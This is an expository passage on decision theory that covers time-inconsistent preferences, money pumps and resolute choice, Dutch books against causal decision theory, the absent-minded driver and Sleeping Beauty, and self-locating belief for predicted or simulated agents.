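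Suppose someone counts everything later than today at half its value. A task has a value to them of −6 on the day they do it and +8 the day after. The day before the task, they halve both values, so the task is worth −3 + 4 = +1 and they plan to do it. On the day itself, they halve only the later benefit, so the task is worth −6 + 4 = −2 and they don't do it.

As in the case of Ulysses, economists distinguish naive, sophisticated and precommitting agents, which *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) defines following Strotz. If the task can wait, a naive agent will plan every day to do it tomorrow. A sophisticated agent knows that it would back out, so it doesn't plan to do the task. A precommitting agent forces its later selves to follow the plan that looks best now. The day before the task, it would pay up to 1 for a way to do this. A fine above 2 for backing out,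 due on the day, would be enough. Strotz himself chose to receive his salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although this lost him interest he could have used.

Strotz did not think the conflict itself was irrational. He thought a rational person must foresee it, but that it is not rational to stick to a plan only because it was once the best one. He also doubted that anyone could say which self's wishes should count, and compared a person over time to an infinity of different individuals. In the example, the earlier self values doing the task at 1 and the later self values it at −2, so abandoning the plan isn't obviously a loss.

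The loss is clearer if the task comes up every day, like exercise. Today's session is worth −2 to today's self, and each later session is worth +1. As long as more than two sessions remain after today's, today's self prefers exercising every day, starting today, to never exercising. But a sophisticated agent that can't bind itself never exercises, because skipping today's session leaves it better off by 2 whatever it does later. Nearly all of its selves end up worse off, by their own standards, than if it had exercised every day.

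### Which ways of discounting are consistent

Strotz showed that when the weight a person gives a future date depends only on how far away it is, their plans are consistent over time only if that weight falls at a constant rate. With a constant rate, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1956 as they do in 1957, so a decision made in 1956 about how to divide consumption between them will still look right in 1957.

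Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step *k* to a reward at step *t*. They prove that the agent is consistent in every environment exactly when

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

where αₖ is a number that does not depend on *t*. If the condition holds, the agent at step *k* has multiplied all its old values by the same number, which cannot change their order. If it fails, the relative weight of some two dates has changed, and one can choose a reward for each date so that the agent's preference between them flips.

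An agent with a fixed lifetime meets the condition, because it gives every reward up to some last step a weight of 1 and keeps those weights as it ages. An agent with a sliding horizon, which always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, does not, because rewards that once had no weight later gain it. Lattimore and Hutter show how bad this can be. Their agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on the longer it waits. If the agent counts only the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never earns anything. An agent that discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step, and one with a lifetime of ten steps would wait until the last and collect 10/11.

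Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies do limited damage. The agent's loss, judged by its initial standards, cannot be much more than the total change in its weights. Rounding errors in a constant discount rate are therefore harmless. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have sliding horizons, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely hurts their play, because few games repeatedly reward delay.

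Everitt and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning" because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That applies only to the naive agent, since the sophisticated one predicts its actions correctly and still can't have the plan it wants. Inconsistency isn't always a sign of short-sightedness either. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that anyone who cares about their overall well-being in all future periods, and not just their momentary pleasures, must be inconsistent. Suppose someone weights tomorrow's well-being at 0.4 and the next day's at 0.1, and each day's well-being already includes that day's concern for its own future. A pleasure two days away counts 0.1 directly and another 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through tomorrow's well-being. The total of 0.26 is 65% of the 0.4 weight on a pleasure tomorrow.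 By tomorrow, the later pleasure will count only 40% as much as the earlier one, so the person may abandon a plan to wait for it.

### The Allais choices in a tree

Changing tastes violate condition 1, which requires a single utility function throughout. Preferences that never change can violate it too. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes someone who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than half that of $3 million, and the second requires it to be less than half. The example is a simple variant of the choices that the economist Maurice Allais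 used in the 1950s to challenge expected utility theory.

Suppose the same choices are arranged in a decision tree. The person has a 1/3 chance of getting nothing. Otherwise they reach a point in the tree where they can take $1 million or toss a coin for $3 million. At the start they plan to toss, because they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But if they reach the choice, they take the $1 million, because they now prefer having it for certain to an even chance of $3 million.

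An exploiter can make money from someone who expects to abandon their plan. Suppose the person holds a ticket for the coin toss, which they will be free to swap for the million if they reach the square. The exploiter offers to cancel this right for $100. The person knows they would otherwise swap, and even after paying $100, they prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. So they pay $100 for a gamble they could have kept for free by not swapping.

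### From consistency to expected utility

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that consistent behaviour in decision trees leads to expected utility. He required an agent at any point in a tree to act as it would if the tree had started there. He also required the results of its behaviour to depend only on which results are available, not on how the tree arranges them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, and a tree leads with probability *p* to a choice between them and otherwise to C. By the first requirement, the agent picks A if it reaches the choice, so its behaviour produces A with probability *p* and otherwise C. By the second, it must also pick that gamble over "B with probability *p* and otherwise C" when choosing directly between the two. This is the independence axiom, which the Allais preferences violate. Combined with the assumption that preferences don't jump when probabilities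 change slightly, it gives expected utility.

The earlier derivation started from expected utility and found that planning in advance agrees with choosing on arrival. Hammond argues in the opposite direction, starting from this agreement as something rationality requires. The two requirements make different assumptions about control. The first leaves the later choice entirely to the later self, while the second asks for the result that an agent with complete control over its later acts would have obtained. Someone who doubts that rationality requires this result of an agent without such control may see the Allais reversal more as bad luck than as bad reasoning.

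Mark Machina replied in 1989 that Hammond's first requirement already assumes the expected utility claim that what might have happened elsewhere has no bearing on how to choose here. An agent with other preferences may still care about a risk it has already borne. Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the loser points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to handing over the treat, and asks for another toss. She can sensibly refuse, because the child has had a fair chance. An Allais agent of Machina's kind reaches the square, counts the one-in-three risk it has just survived as part of the gamble, and still prefers to toss for the $3 million, so it doesn't need power over its later self to carry out its plan.

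The mother's reason is a good one, but it is compatible with expected utility if "gets the treat after a fair toss" and "gets the treat" count as different outcomes. It is harder to find a corresponding reason for someone who only wants money. A resolute chooser doesn't need such a reason, because it tosses the coin as planned even if it prefers the certain million when it reaches the square.

### Can resoluteness stop a money pump?

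Gustafsson defends Hammond's first requirement, which he calls decision-tree separability, and rejects resolute choice. He argues with money pumps, in which an agent with certain preferences pays for something it could have kept for free. In one example, an academic in 1955 holds an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 but prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 because the salary is much higher. The academic also prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one, because each step up in rank lowers the salary by only $500. A dean can therefore charge the academic $20 for each swap, from full to assistant to associate and back to full.

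An academic who knows all this in advance can stop before completing the cycle of trades. Gustafsson therefore uses a sequence in which foresight leads the academic to pay. The academic can first pay $20 to keep the full professorship and end the matter. If they decline, they can take the associate post. If they decline that too, they choose between the assistant post and the full professorship. At that last step they would pick the assistant post, so the second step is a choice between associate and assistant, and they would pick associate. At the first step, the alternative to paying is therefore the associate post, so they pay the $20. They could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing to pay and turning down both other posts. Since the reasoning leads them to stop at the first step, it doesn't require them to trust their own rationality after an irrational move.

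A critic can object that declining everything was not available, because the academic couldn't make their later self do it. Gustafsson accepts this as a defence of the first choice, but he criticises the preferences that made the free option unavailable. This answer seems fair for an agent with fixed preferences. It applies less easily to Strotz's people, because their present preferences may be unobjectionable and the problem is that they will have different ones later.

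Gustafsson considers several accounts of how resoluteness might work:

- The agent could follow its plan against its own preference at the time, which he thinks is plainly irrational if that preference already takes in everything it cares about.
- It could change its preferences when it adopts the plan, but having to do so suggests that there was something wrong with them before.
- It could make itself unable to deviate. That would be an extra option at the start, which the original problem did not contain, and the exploiter could make it expensive.
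- It could simply care about sticking to plans. Gustafsson replies that having once decided on something gives nobody a reason to do it, and that caring about what one could have had earlier is like caring about a sunk cost.

The last reply is the most important, because without it an agent could justify almost any sequence of choices by caring about its history. It is also the least formal, since Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what a person may rationally want, which a purely formal decision theory would not do. Some people who value keeping their word will not accept the restriction. Wlodek Rabinowicz had earlier questioned, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational. His own pump works against agents with foresight, but only if the exploiter keeps coming back.

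### An offer that a causalist cannot refuse

Maximising expected utility is not always enough to avoid such losses. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a buyer who can buy one of two boxes for $1, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and both believe her prediction is 75% accurate. The buyer's tastes never change, but condition 2 fails because the contents of the boxes depend on a prediction of the buyer's choice.

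A CDT agent cannot affect what is in the boxes, so it asks how likely each one is to contain money. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities it gives to the seller having predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then

P(money in box 1) + P(money in box 2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

so at least one box has a probability of at least 1/2. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and the agent buys. But whichever box it buys contains money only 25% of the time, so on average it loses $0.25. The agent itself comes to this view as soon as it has paid. EDT uses the 25% from the beginning and buys nothing.

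A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday and can only predict it. It expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if it knew that it would be using CDT on Tuesday, so the fault lies in Tuesday's choice.

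Oesterheld notes that several people independently found similar arguments. These arguments matter because, according to Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory*, most defenders of CDT distrust the intuitions behind the usual counterexamples, and losing money for no benefit is harder to dismiss as a matter of intuition.

### What causalists can reply

One reply is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the possibility that the adversarial offer is unrealizable, but doesn't settle the question. However, if the seller can do even slightly better than guessing which box the buyer will take, some amount above $2 makes the boxes attractive to the buyer and profitable for the seller. At 55% accuracy, $2.10 would work. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program for playing rock-paper-scissors that had won 61%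 more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

If the buyer picks a box by tossing a coin and the seller can't predict the result, the buyer earns $0.50 on average. But a CDT agent never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the box that looks better, and it will prefer not to toss if the seller can see that it is tossing a coin and then empties both boxes. If the buyer can't randomise, it doesn't help to require that its policy be ratifiable, meaning that each choice must still look best given that the agent is making it. Knowing that it will take one box makes the other look better, and knowing that it will take neither makes both look worth buying.

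Another defence is that an agent's perspective may reasonably change over time. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for a CDT agent that would pay to commit itself before Newcomb's prediction but not afterwards, when it can no longer influence the prediction. But in the Monday version, the agent loses no such influence between its two choices, since the seller has already made her prediction on Sunday. The agent sees Tuesday's purchase differently on Tuesday only because it is now making that choice.

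Causalists might instead modify the theory so that an agent follows on Tuesday the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the guaranteed loss, since refusing both offers is better than paying $0.20 to escape. But on Monday the boxes are already full or empty, so by causal reasoning the best policy is to refuse the Monday offer and then buy a box. The agent then loses $0.25 on average, which is more than the certain loss of $0.20. An agent that follows Barnett's policy-based CDT does better. It buys nothing, because it also counts the effect of its policy on the earlier prediction.

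Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, appeals to risk aversion in similar cases, though he regards the general problem of self-undermining choices as open. In the adversarial offer, ordinary risk aversion gives weak protection against a good predictor. At 99% accuracy the seller can promise $90 per box and still make a profit, and few people are cautious enough to refuse to pay $1 for what they believe is at least an even chance of $90. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more robust approach, in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution under which it does worst. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 under another, so the buyer declines both. The same buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

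EDT avoids this trap, but it also leads agents to pay to prevent their own later choices. The policy-evidential agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid a free look into Newcomb's opaque box, because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that an identifiable event, seeing what is in the box, separates the two perspectives here, unlike in the Monday and Tuesday case. Demski also finds that both theories are dynamically inconsistent but that only CDT falls to this kind of Dutch book, and is unsure how much weight that difference should carry. It should carry some, since the CDT agent can't point to such an event. But evidentialists are poorly placed to criticize CDT for a loss of $0.20 when their own theory can lead them to pay far more.

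### Satan's Apple and the power to bind oneself

In the puzzle of Satan's apple, Eve is expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces of the apple. The puzzle involves no predictor, and Eve's tastes don't change. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, separate two versions of it. In one, Eve chooses the whole set of pieces at once. Satan argues that she should include each piece, since each is worth having whatever else she takes. That kind of argument works for finite choices. If you have finitely many outfits, and one pair of trousers goes better than any other pair with every combination of your other clothes, then your best outfit includes that pair. Eve has no best set of pieces, so the argument fails and she can settle for a large finite number.

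In the other version she decides about one piece at a time, and what she should do depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking a million pieces and no more. If she believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the others, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them all, she should refuse it. But if she is sure that no choice of hers will affect any later one, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take every piece and be expelled. Planning to stop at a million won't help, because after the millionth piece she will have every reason to take another. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Each adviser is right to recommend taking it, and none of them can prevent her expulsion.

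In their view, rationality has no rules for whole sequences of choices beyond those for each choice, because people only ever face one decision at a time. So Eve has done nothing irrational. But they think rationality can require agents to bind themselves to a plan, provided they are able to. Suppose Fred must say "0" or "1" infinitely many times, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer makes any difference, so he says "0" every time and wins nothing. If he could have made success more likely by forming an intention at the start to keep saying "1", they think he was irrational not to form it.

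Eve's preferences have no obvious defect, yet agents in cases like hers are open to money pumps. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) also concludes that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation can rescue these agents, money-pump arguments are invalid. Gustafsson replies to a related case, in which someone receives ever larger sums for accepting each of an infinite series of trades but loses everything and more if they accept them all. Gustafsson argues that they cannot be required to accept every trade, because they would then foresee this at the first trade and walk away. This reply doesn't obviously help Eve, because she can't walk away. Refusing one piece doesn't stop Satan from offering the next, and if she expects to take infinitely many of the others, refusing this one gains her nothing.

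Ordinary willpower would not be enough for Eve either. Any binding would have to be extraordinarily strong, a point Arntzenius and colleagues credit to James Dreier. Suppose she resolves to refuse every piece but has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in to each one. Over infinitely many pieces, she will give in infinitely often with probability 1, so by causal reasoning she might as well eat the apple.

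## Agents that forget, and agents that are predicted

An agent that forgets can want to abandon its plan even if its tastes never change, nobody predicts it and it has only two choices to make. Forgetting violates condition 3, perfect recall, while prediction violates condition 2, that the instructions for one situation have no effect elsewhere. In both cases a single instruction can affect the outcome in several places. An agent that considers only its current choice may overlook some of these effects, depending largely on what it believes about which choice it is facing.

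### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second junction. Leaving at the first junction takes him to a dangerous area, worth 0, and driving past both takes him to a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other, so his policy must give the same instruction for both.

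If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can also randomise. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he reaches the motel with probability *p*² and home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so his policy is worth

V(p) = p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Choosing at random at each junction helps the driver because it sometimes makes him act differently at two junctions he can't tell apart. Choosing at random between complete policies at the start would not help him.

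Now he reaches a junction. He always knew he would, and his preferences have not changed. If his plan was to continue every time, he is equally likely to be at either junction, so leaving seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, twice what his plan gives him.

The better plan runs into the same trouble. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two-thirds of the time. His credence, or degree of belief, that he is at the first should therefore be 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he reconsiders *p* for this junction and any later one, its value seems to be

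(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p)

The driver's expected payoff is 1.6 for the planned *p* = 2/3 and 1.8 for *p* = 1/3, so he wants to leave more often than he planned. But a driver who leaves more often reaches the second junction less often, so his credence about which junction he is at must also change. He stops wanting to revise his policy only at *p* = 4/9, and the expected payoff of that policy, judged from the bar, is about 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox because a good plan seems to conflict with maximising expected utility at the moment of acting.

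### Deciding at one junction only

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one junction can decide only what he does at that junction. He knows that the same reasoning will apply at the other junction, but he has to take his behaviour there as given.

Suppose, then, that he holds the other junction fixed at continuing with probability 2/3. If he is at the first junction and continues, he will end up at the motel with probability 2/3 and at home with probability 1/3, which is worth 2. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. The two options are therefore worth

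Continue: (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5

Leave: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 8/5

Continuing and leaving are equally good for him, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. No other policy has this property, because for a driver who continues with probability *p*, continuing is better than leaving by (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*), which is zero only when *p* = 2/3.

The test works because the numerator is the slope of V(p). Suppose the driver raises *p* by a tiny amount ε. The chance that this changes his action at both junctions on one trip is of order ε², which is negligible. The change in V is therefore ε times a sum over the junctions, where each term is the expected number of visits to a junction multiplied by the gain from continuing there. Dividing the sum by the total expected number of visits, 1 + *p*, gives the driver's own comparison of the two actions. If V is already as high as possible,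 neither action can look like an improvement. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the same holds generally for an agent that forgets. Every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable, meaning that each action it chooses is best given that the agent is following it.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept this as one reasonable way to think at a junction, but not the only one. They ask why the driver should treat a change of action now as no evidence about what he will do later, "despite the fact that identical circumstances will appear later on". The objection has some force. A causal driver who plans always to leave will conclude that he must be at the first junction. If he continues just this once, he expects to leave at the next junction and get home, so continuing seems to be worth 4, which is more than any policy available to him is worth. The causal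 calculation can check whether a policy is stable, but as *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, it is a first-order approximation and can give unreasonable values for behaviour far from the policy the agent is following.

Itzhak Gilboa went further than Aumann and colleagues by treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to reach the highway's first junction. In this model, one agent can always leave the highway while the other always continues. They then get home half the time, for an average payoff of 2, which a single absent-minded driver cannot achieve.

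In a post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver doesn't just work out the best plan again at each junction and follow it. An updateless agent does this, and it never needs a credence about which junction it has reached. This is simpler than the causal calculation, but the causal calculation is still useful because it shows that a driver can keep to the best plan without ignoring his beliefs about where he is.

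### Beliefs about where one is

The rule that gave the driver a credence of 3/5 is called generalised thirding. Let *s* be a situation in which the agent might be choosing, and #(s) the number of times that it occurs. An agent with policy π should have credence

P(s | π) = E[#(s) | π] / Σₛ′ E[#(s′) | π]

so its credence in each situation is proportional to how often it expects to be there. Philosophers call beliefs of this kind self-locating, because they concern the believer's place in the world as well as what the world is like.

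The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. A thirder thinks that when Beauty wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because on average two of every three wakings follow tails. A halfer says 1/2, because Beauty always knew that she would wake, so waking has taught her nothing about the coin.

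A halfer driver would keep the original probability of each complete trip and divide it equally among the junctions on that trip. If *p* is 2/3, the driver then has credence 2/3 in being at the first junction. Continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3, so the best plan no longer passes the causal test. A causal driver with these beliefs would settle on *p* at about 0.74, which is slightly worse than 2/3.

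Thirding has an odd consequence of its own. The driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 at a junction, although he knew that he would get there. Beforehand, he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but on the road he would refuse it. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion piece by Aumann, Hart and Perry, helps to explain such shifts. A passenger's trip ends at A with probability 1/2, at B with probability 1/4 and at C with probability 1/4. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the trip ends at C, so buying one at the start loses $5 on average. But a passenger who buys a ticket at every junction gets one on trips to A and two on the others, and gains $5 on average. The second ticket is worth buying because the trip can no longer end at A. The passenger can consistently refuse a ticket at the start and buy them on the road, since buying at the start gives them one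 ticket on every trip, while buying at every junction gives them a second ticket only on trips that go past A.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, think that the driver should maximise his valuation at the junction, after letting his credence vary with *p*. That valuation is

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. They argue that no other choice protects him from a series of bets that would guarantee a loss. In the discussion of Dai's post, a commenter derived the same formula and rejected it as a guide to driving, because it counts a trip twice if it passes both junctions, even though the driver is paid only once. The formula gives the right price for bets offered separately at each junction. For choosing how to drive, the commenter's objection seems decisive, since continuing with probability 0.53 is worth only about 1.27 from the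 bar.

### Which beliefs go with which theory

Thirding helped the driver because he was reasoning causally. The philosopher Rachael Briggs showed that thirding is the best belief rule for an agent who uses CDT, while halfing is best for one who uses EDT.

Suppose someone offers Beauty a bet each time she wakes. She loses $1 if the coin landed tails and wins a prize if it landed heads. She is sure she will answer the same way at every waking, so accepting means losing $2 in total on tails. The following table gives the value of accepting, as judged before the experiment and on waking.

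| How Beauty values the bet | Prize of $1.10 | Prize of $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |
| CDT with thirding | −$0.30 | +$0.33 |
| EDT with halfing | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |
| CDT with halfing | +$0.05 | +$1.00 |
| EDT with thirding | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |

CDT with halfing accepts the bad bet because it counts only the $1 at stake now and so gives tails too little weight. EDT with thirding refuses the good bet because it counts tails twice, by giving it a higher probability and by treating today's answer as evidence of another $1 lost. CDT with thirding and EDT with halfing count the second waking once, so they agree with the original judgement about which bets to take.

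An exploiter can turn either mistake into a certain loss. Before the experiment, an EDT thirder would accept a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, given a tiny inducement. At each waking, it would also accept a bet that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. In total, it loses about $5 however the coin lands. Briggs proved that the two sound pairings are safe from such schemes, provided that the agent is sure to bet the same way at wakings it can't tell apart and that its accepting a bet gives no evidence about the coin.

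The same pairing works for the driver. An EDT halfer treats his choice of *p* as settling what happens at both junctions and keeps the original probabilities of the trips. He therefore values *p* at V(p) and chooses *p* = 2/3.

Philosophers still disagree about how confident Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, argues that everyone should be a thirder, using a version of the story in which Beauty has a lucid dream each day. If that is right, EDT agents have a problem, because they can't become halfers just to avoid losing money. In any case, it would be strange for the probability that a coin landed heads to depend on how someone intends to choose between bets.

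### An agent that might be the prediction

If a predictor works by simulating an agent, that agent resembles one that forgets. In Newcomb's problem, it may be unable to tell whether it is really facing the boxes or is the simulation that determines what goes into them. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) develops this idea, which several earlier writers had suggested. If the agent gives each possibility a credence of one half, taking one box is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, even by causal reasoning, because a simulated choice to take one box causes the million to be there.

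The argument holds only if the simulated agent cares about the money the real agent will get. An agent that cared only about its own comfort during the simulation would have no reason to take one box.

The calculation also works for a less reliable predictor, such as one that is right 75% of the time. Ex ante, taking one box is then worth $750,000, while taking both is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. On heads it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, matching Beauty's awakenings. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation and favours one box by $332,667. A halfer has a credence of 1/4 and favours one box by $249,250.

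The two rules can disagree if the transparent box holds more. With $400,000 in it, taking one box is worth $750,000 ex ante and taking both is worth $650,000. The causal thirder still prefers one box, because a third of $1,000,000 is more than two-thirds of $400,000. The causal halfer compares $250,000 with $300,000 and takes both boxes.

Similar reasoning can make a causal agent pay in counterfactual mugging. In this problem, a predictor flips a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on tails. Suppose that on heads the predictor simulates the agent being asked. An agent that hears the request then has equal credence in being real after tails and being simulated after heads. Paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the coin flip. The agent updates on everything it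 learns, but hearing the request doesn't rule out heads. If it could be certain that it was not a simulation, it would refuse.

### Dependence without simulation

Many predictors don't simulate anyone, and one agent's behaviour can be evidence about another's even if neither makes predictions. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe the connection more generally. A dependant is a part of the environment whose behaviour the agent believes depends on its policy. A dependence function *F* gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. For an exact copy, F(p) = p.

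Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate each time with probability

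F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave in exactly this way if, at each decision, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulations in all, so by generalised thirding Dorothea has credence 6/7 that she is one of them.

A dependence function can arise from a fixed number of simulations exactly when one can write it as a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions, with no negative coefficients. The function F(p) = 4p(1 − p), for example, fails this requirement. Under this function, the dependant always cooperates if the agent randomises evenly, but never does if the agent always defects. If the dependant runs a finite number of simulations of the evenly randomising agent, they might all defect by chance. The dependant could not then distinguish the agent from one that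 always defects, so it would sometimes have to defect too.

For other cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule with the unlovely name of generalised generalised thirding. It requires only that *F* be differentiable, so that a small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on the dependant. If the agent moves slightly from policy π towards another policy π′, then

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε · ρ · (τ(π′) − F(π))

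where τ(π′) is the behaviour that the dependant moves towards and ρ is a weight for how fast it moves. The agent's credence in being at *s* is then proportional to E[#(s)] multiplied by the weight of the dependant that acts there. When the agent imagines being a dependant, it also assumes that its action is translated by τ into the dependant's behaviour.

In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of acting at random, so if she intends to cooperate with probability p, she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates both times with that same probability, so she cooperates at each decision with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial. Dorothea's best policy ex ante is always to intend to cooperate. One suitable choice of weights is 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora. Because Theodora acts twice, Dorothea's credence that she is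 Dorothea is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6. If she is Dorothea, cooperating lowers her payoff by 2. If she is Theodora, it raises the probability that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which adds 0.6 to her expected payoff. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff, by (5/6) × 0.6 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6.

Cooper and colleagues prove that if the dependence function *F* is differentiable and the dependants' random choices at different times are independent, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a CDT agent with beliefs of this kind. If *F* is continuous but not differentiable, they can still approximate it with more and more simulations, and some ratifiable policies of the approximate problems converge to the optimal policies.

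The credences look more like a way of tracking what a policy affects than like beliefs about who one is. One could double Theodora's weight and halve the effect of each imagined action, and Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall from 1/6 to 1/11 without changing which policies are ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues also let an agent give credence to being someone whose observations differ from its own, because otherwise twins who wore differently coloured shoes could tell themselves apart and would go back to defecting. But then a person who can see her own shoes, and has no reason to think that anyone is simulating her, would have to believe that she is probably her sister.

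The method also makes CDT more like EDT than a causalist may want. It evaluates policies ex ante by conditioning on them, regardless of how the dependence arises. In the parasite problem, an agent whose policy is evidence of infection could treat the parasite as a dependant and would then refuse to pet the kitten, as an EDT agent does.

### Where no beliefs are enough

Cooper and colleagues also prove that if dependence functions may be discontinuous, no reasonable rule for self-locating belief can always make the optimal policy ratifiable. They call a rule reasonable if, whenever an exact copy of the agent might exist, the agent gives some credence to being that copy and thinks that its own action makes the copy more likely to do the same. The agent must also give no credence to being in situations that could not occur under its policy.

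In a simple case, an agent can take $1 or knock on a door. Someone behind the door pays $2 to an agent whose policy was never to knock, and nothing to one whose policy gave knocking any positive probability. Never knocking is the best policy, since any other earns less than $1 on average. But an agent with that policy never reaches the door, so it can only be at the first choice. There it believes that the person behind the door would pay it $2, so it wants to knock. No credence it is allowed to have would change this, and it can keep to the best policy only by choosing the policy as a whole.

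They also show that the assumption of independent randomisation is necessary. Without it, generalised thirding can fail, as the driver's case shows. Suppose that his randomising device gives the same result at both junctions. He then cannot continue at one and leave at the other, so his best policy is always to continue, for a payoff of 1. But at a junction he again thinks that leaving is worth 2, because he supposes that he can change his action there without changing it at the other junction.

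The results for the driver assume that, at either junction, he can't tell which one he has reached. He might instead recognise the first junction when he is there, but be unsure where he is when he reaches the second. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes the assumption in this direction and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test of Aumann and colleagues.

### Bad policies that pass

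A ratifiable policy can be poor even when every optimal policy is ratifiable. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses again. Suppose that going right twice is worth 2, going left twice is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0. An agent that expects to go left the second time does best to go left the first time. At the second choice, it believes that it went left before, so it goes left again. Each choice is best given the other, but the agent gets 1 when it could have had 2. With perfect recall, an agent that had gone right first would know this and go right again, so backward induction would lead it to go right both times.

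The first version of the twins' problem is worse. Three of Dorothea's policies are ratifiable, and judged ex ante they are worth:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

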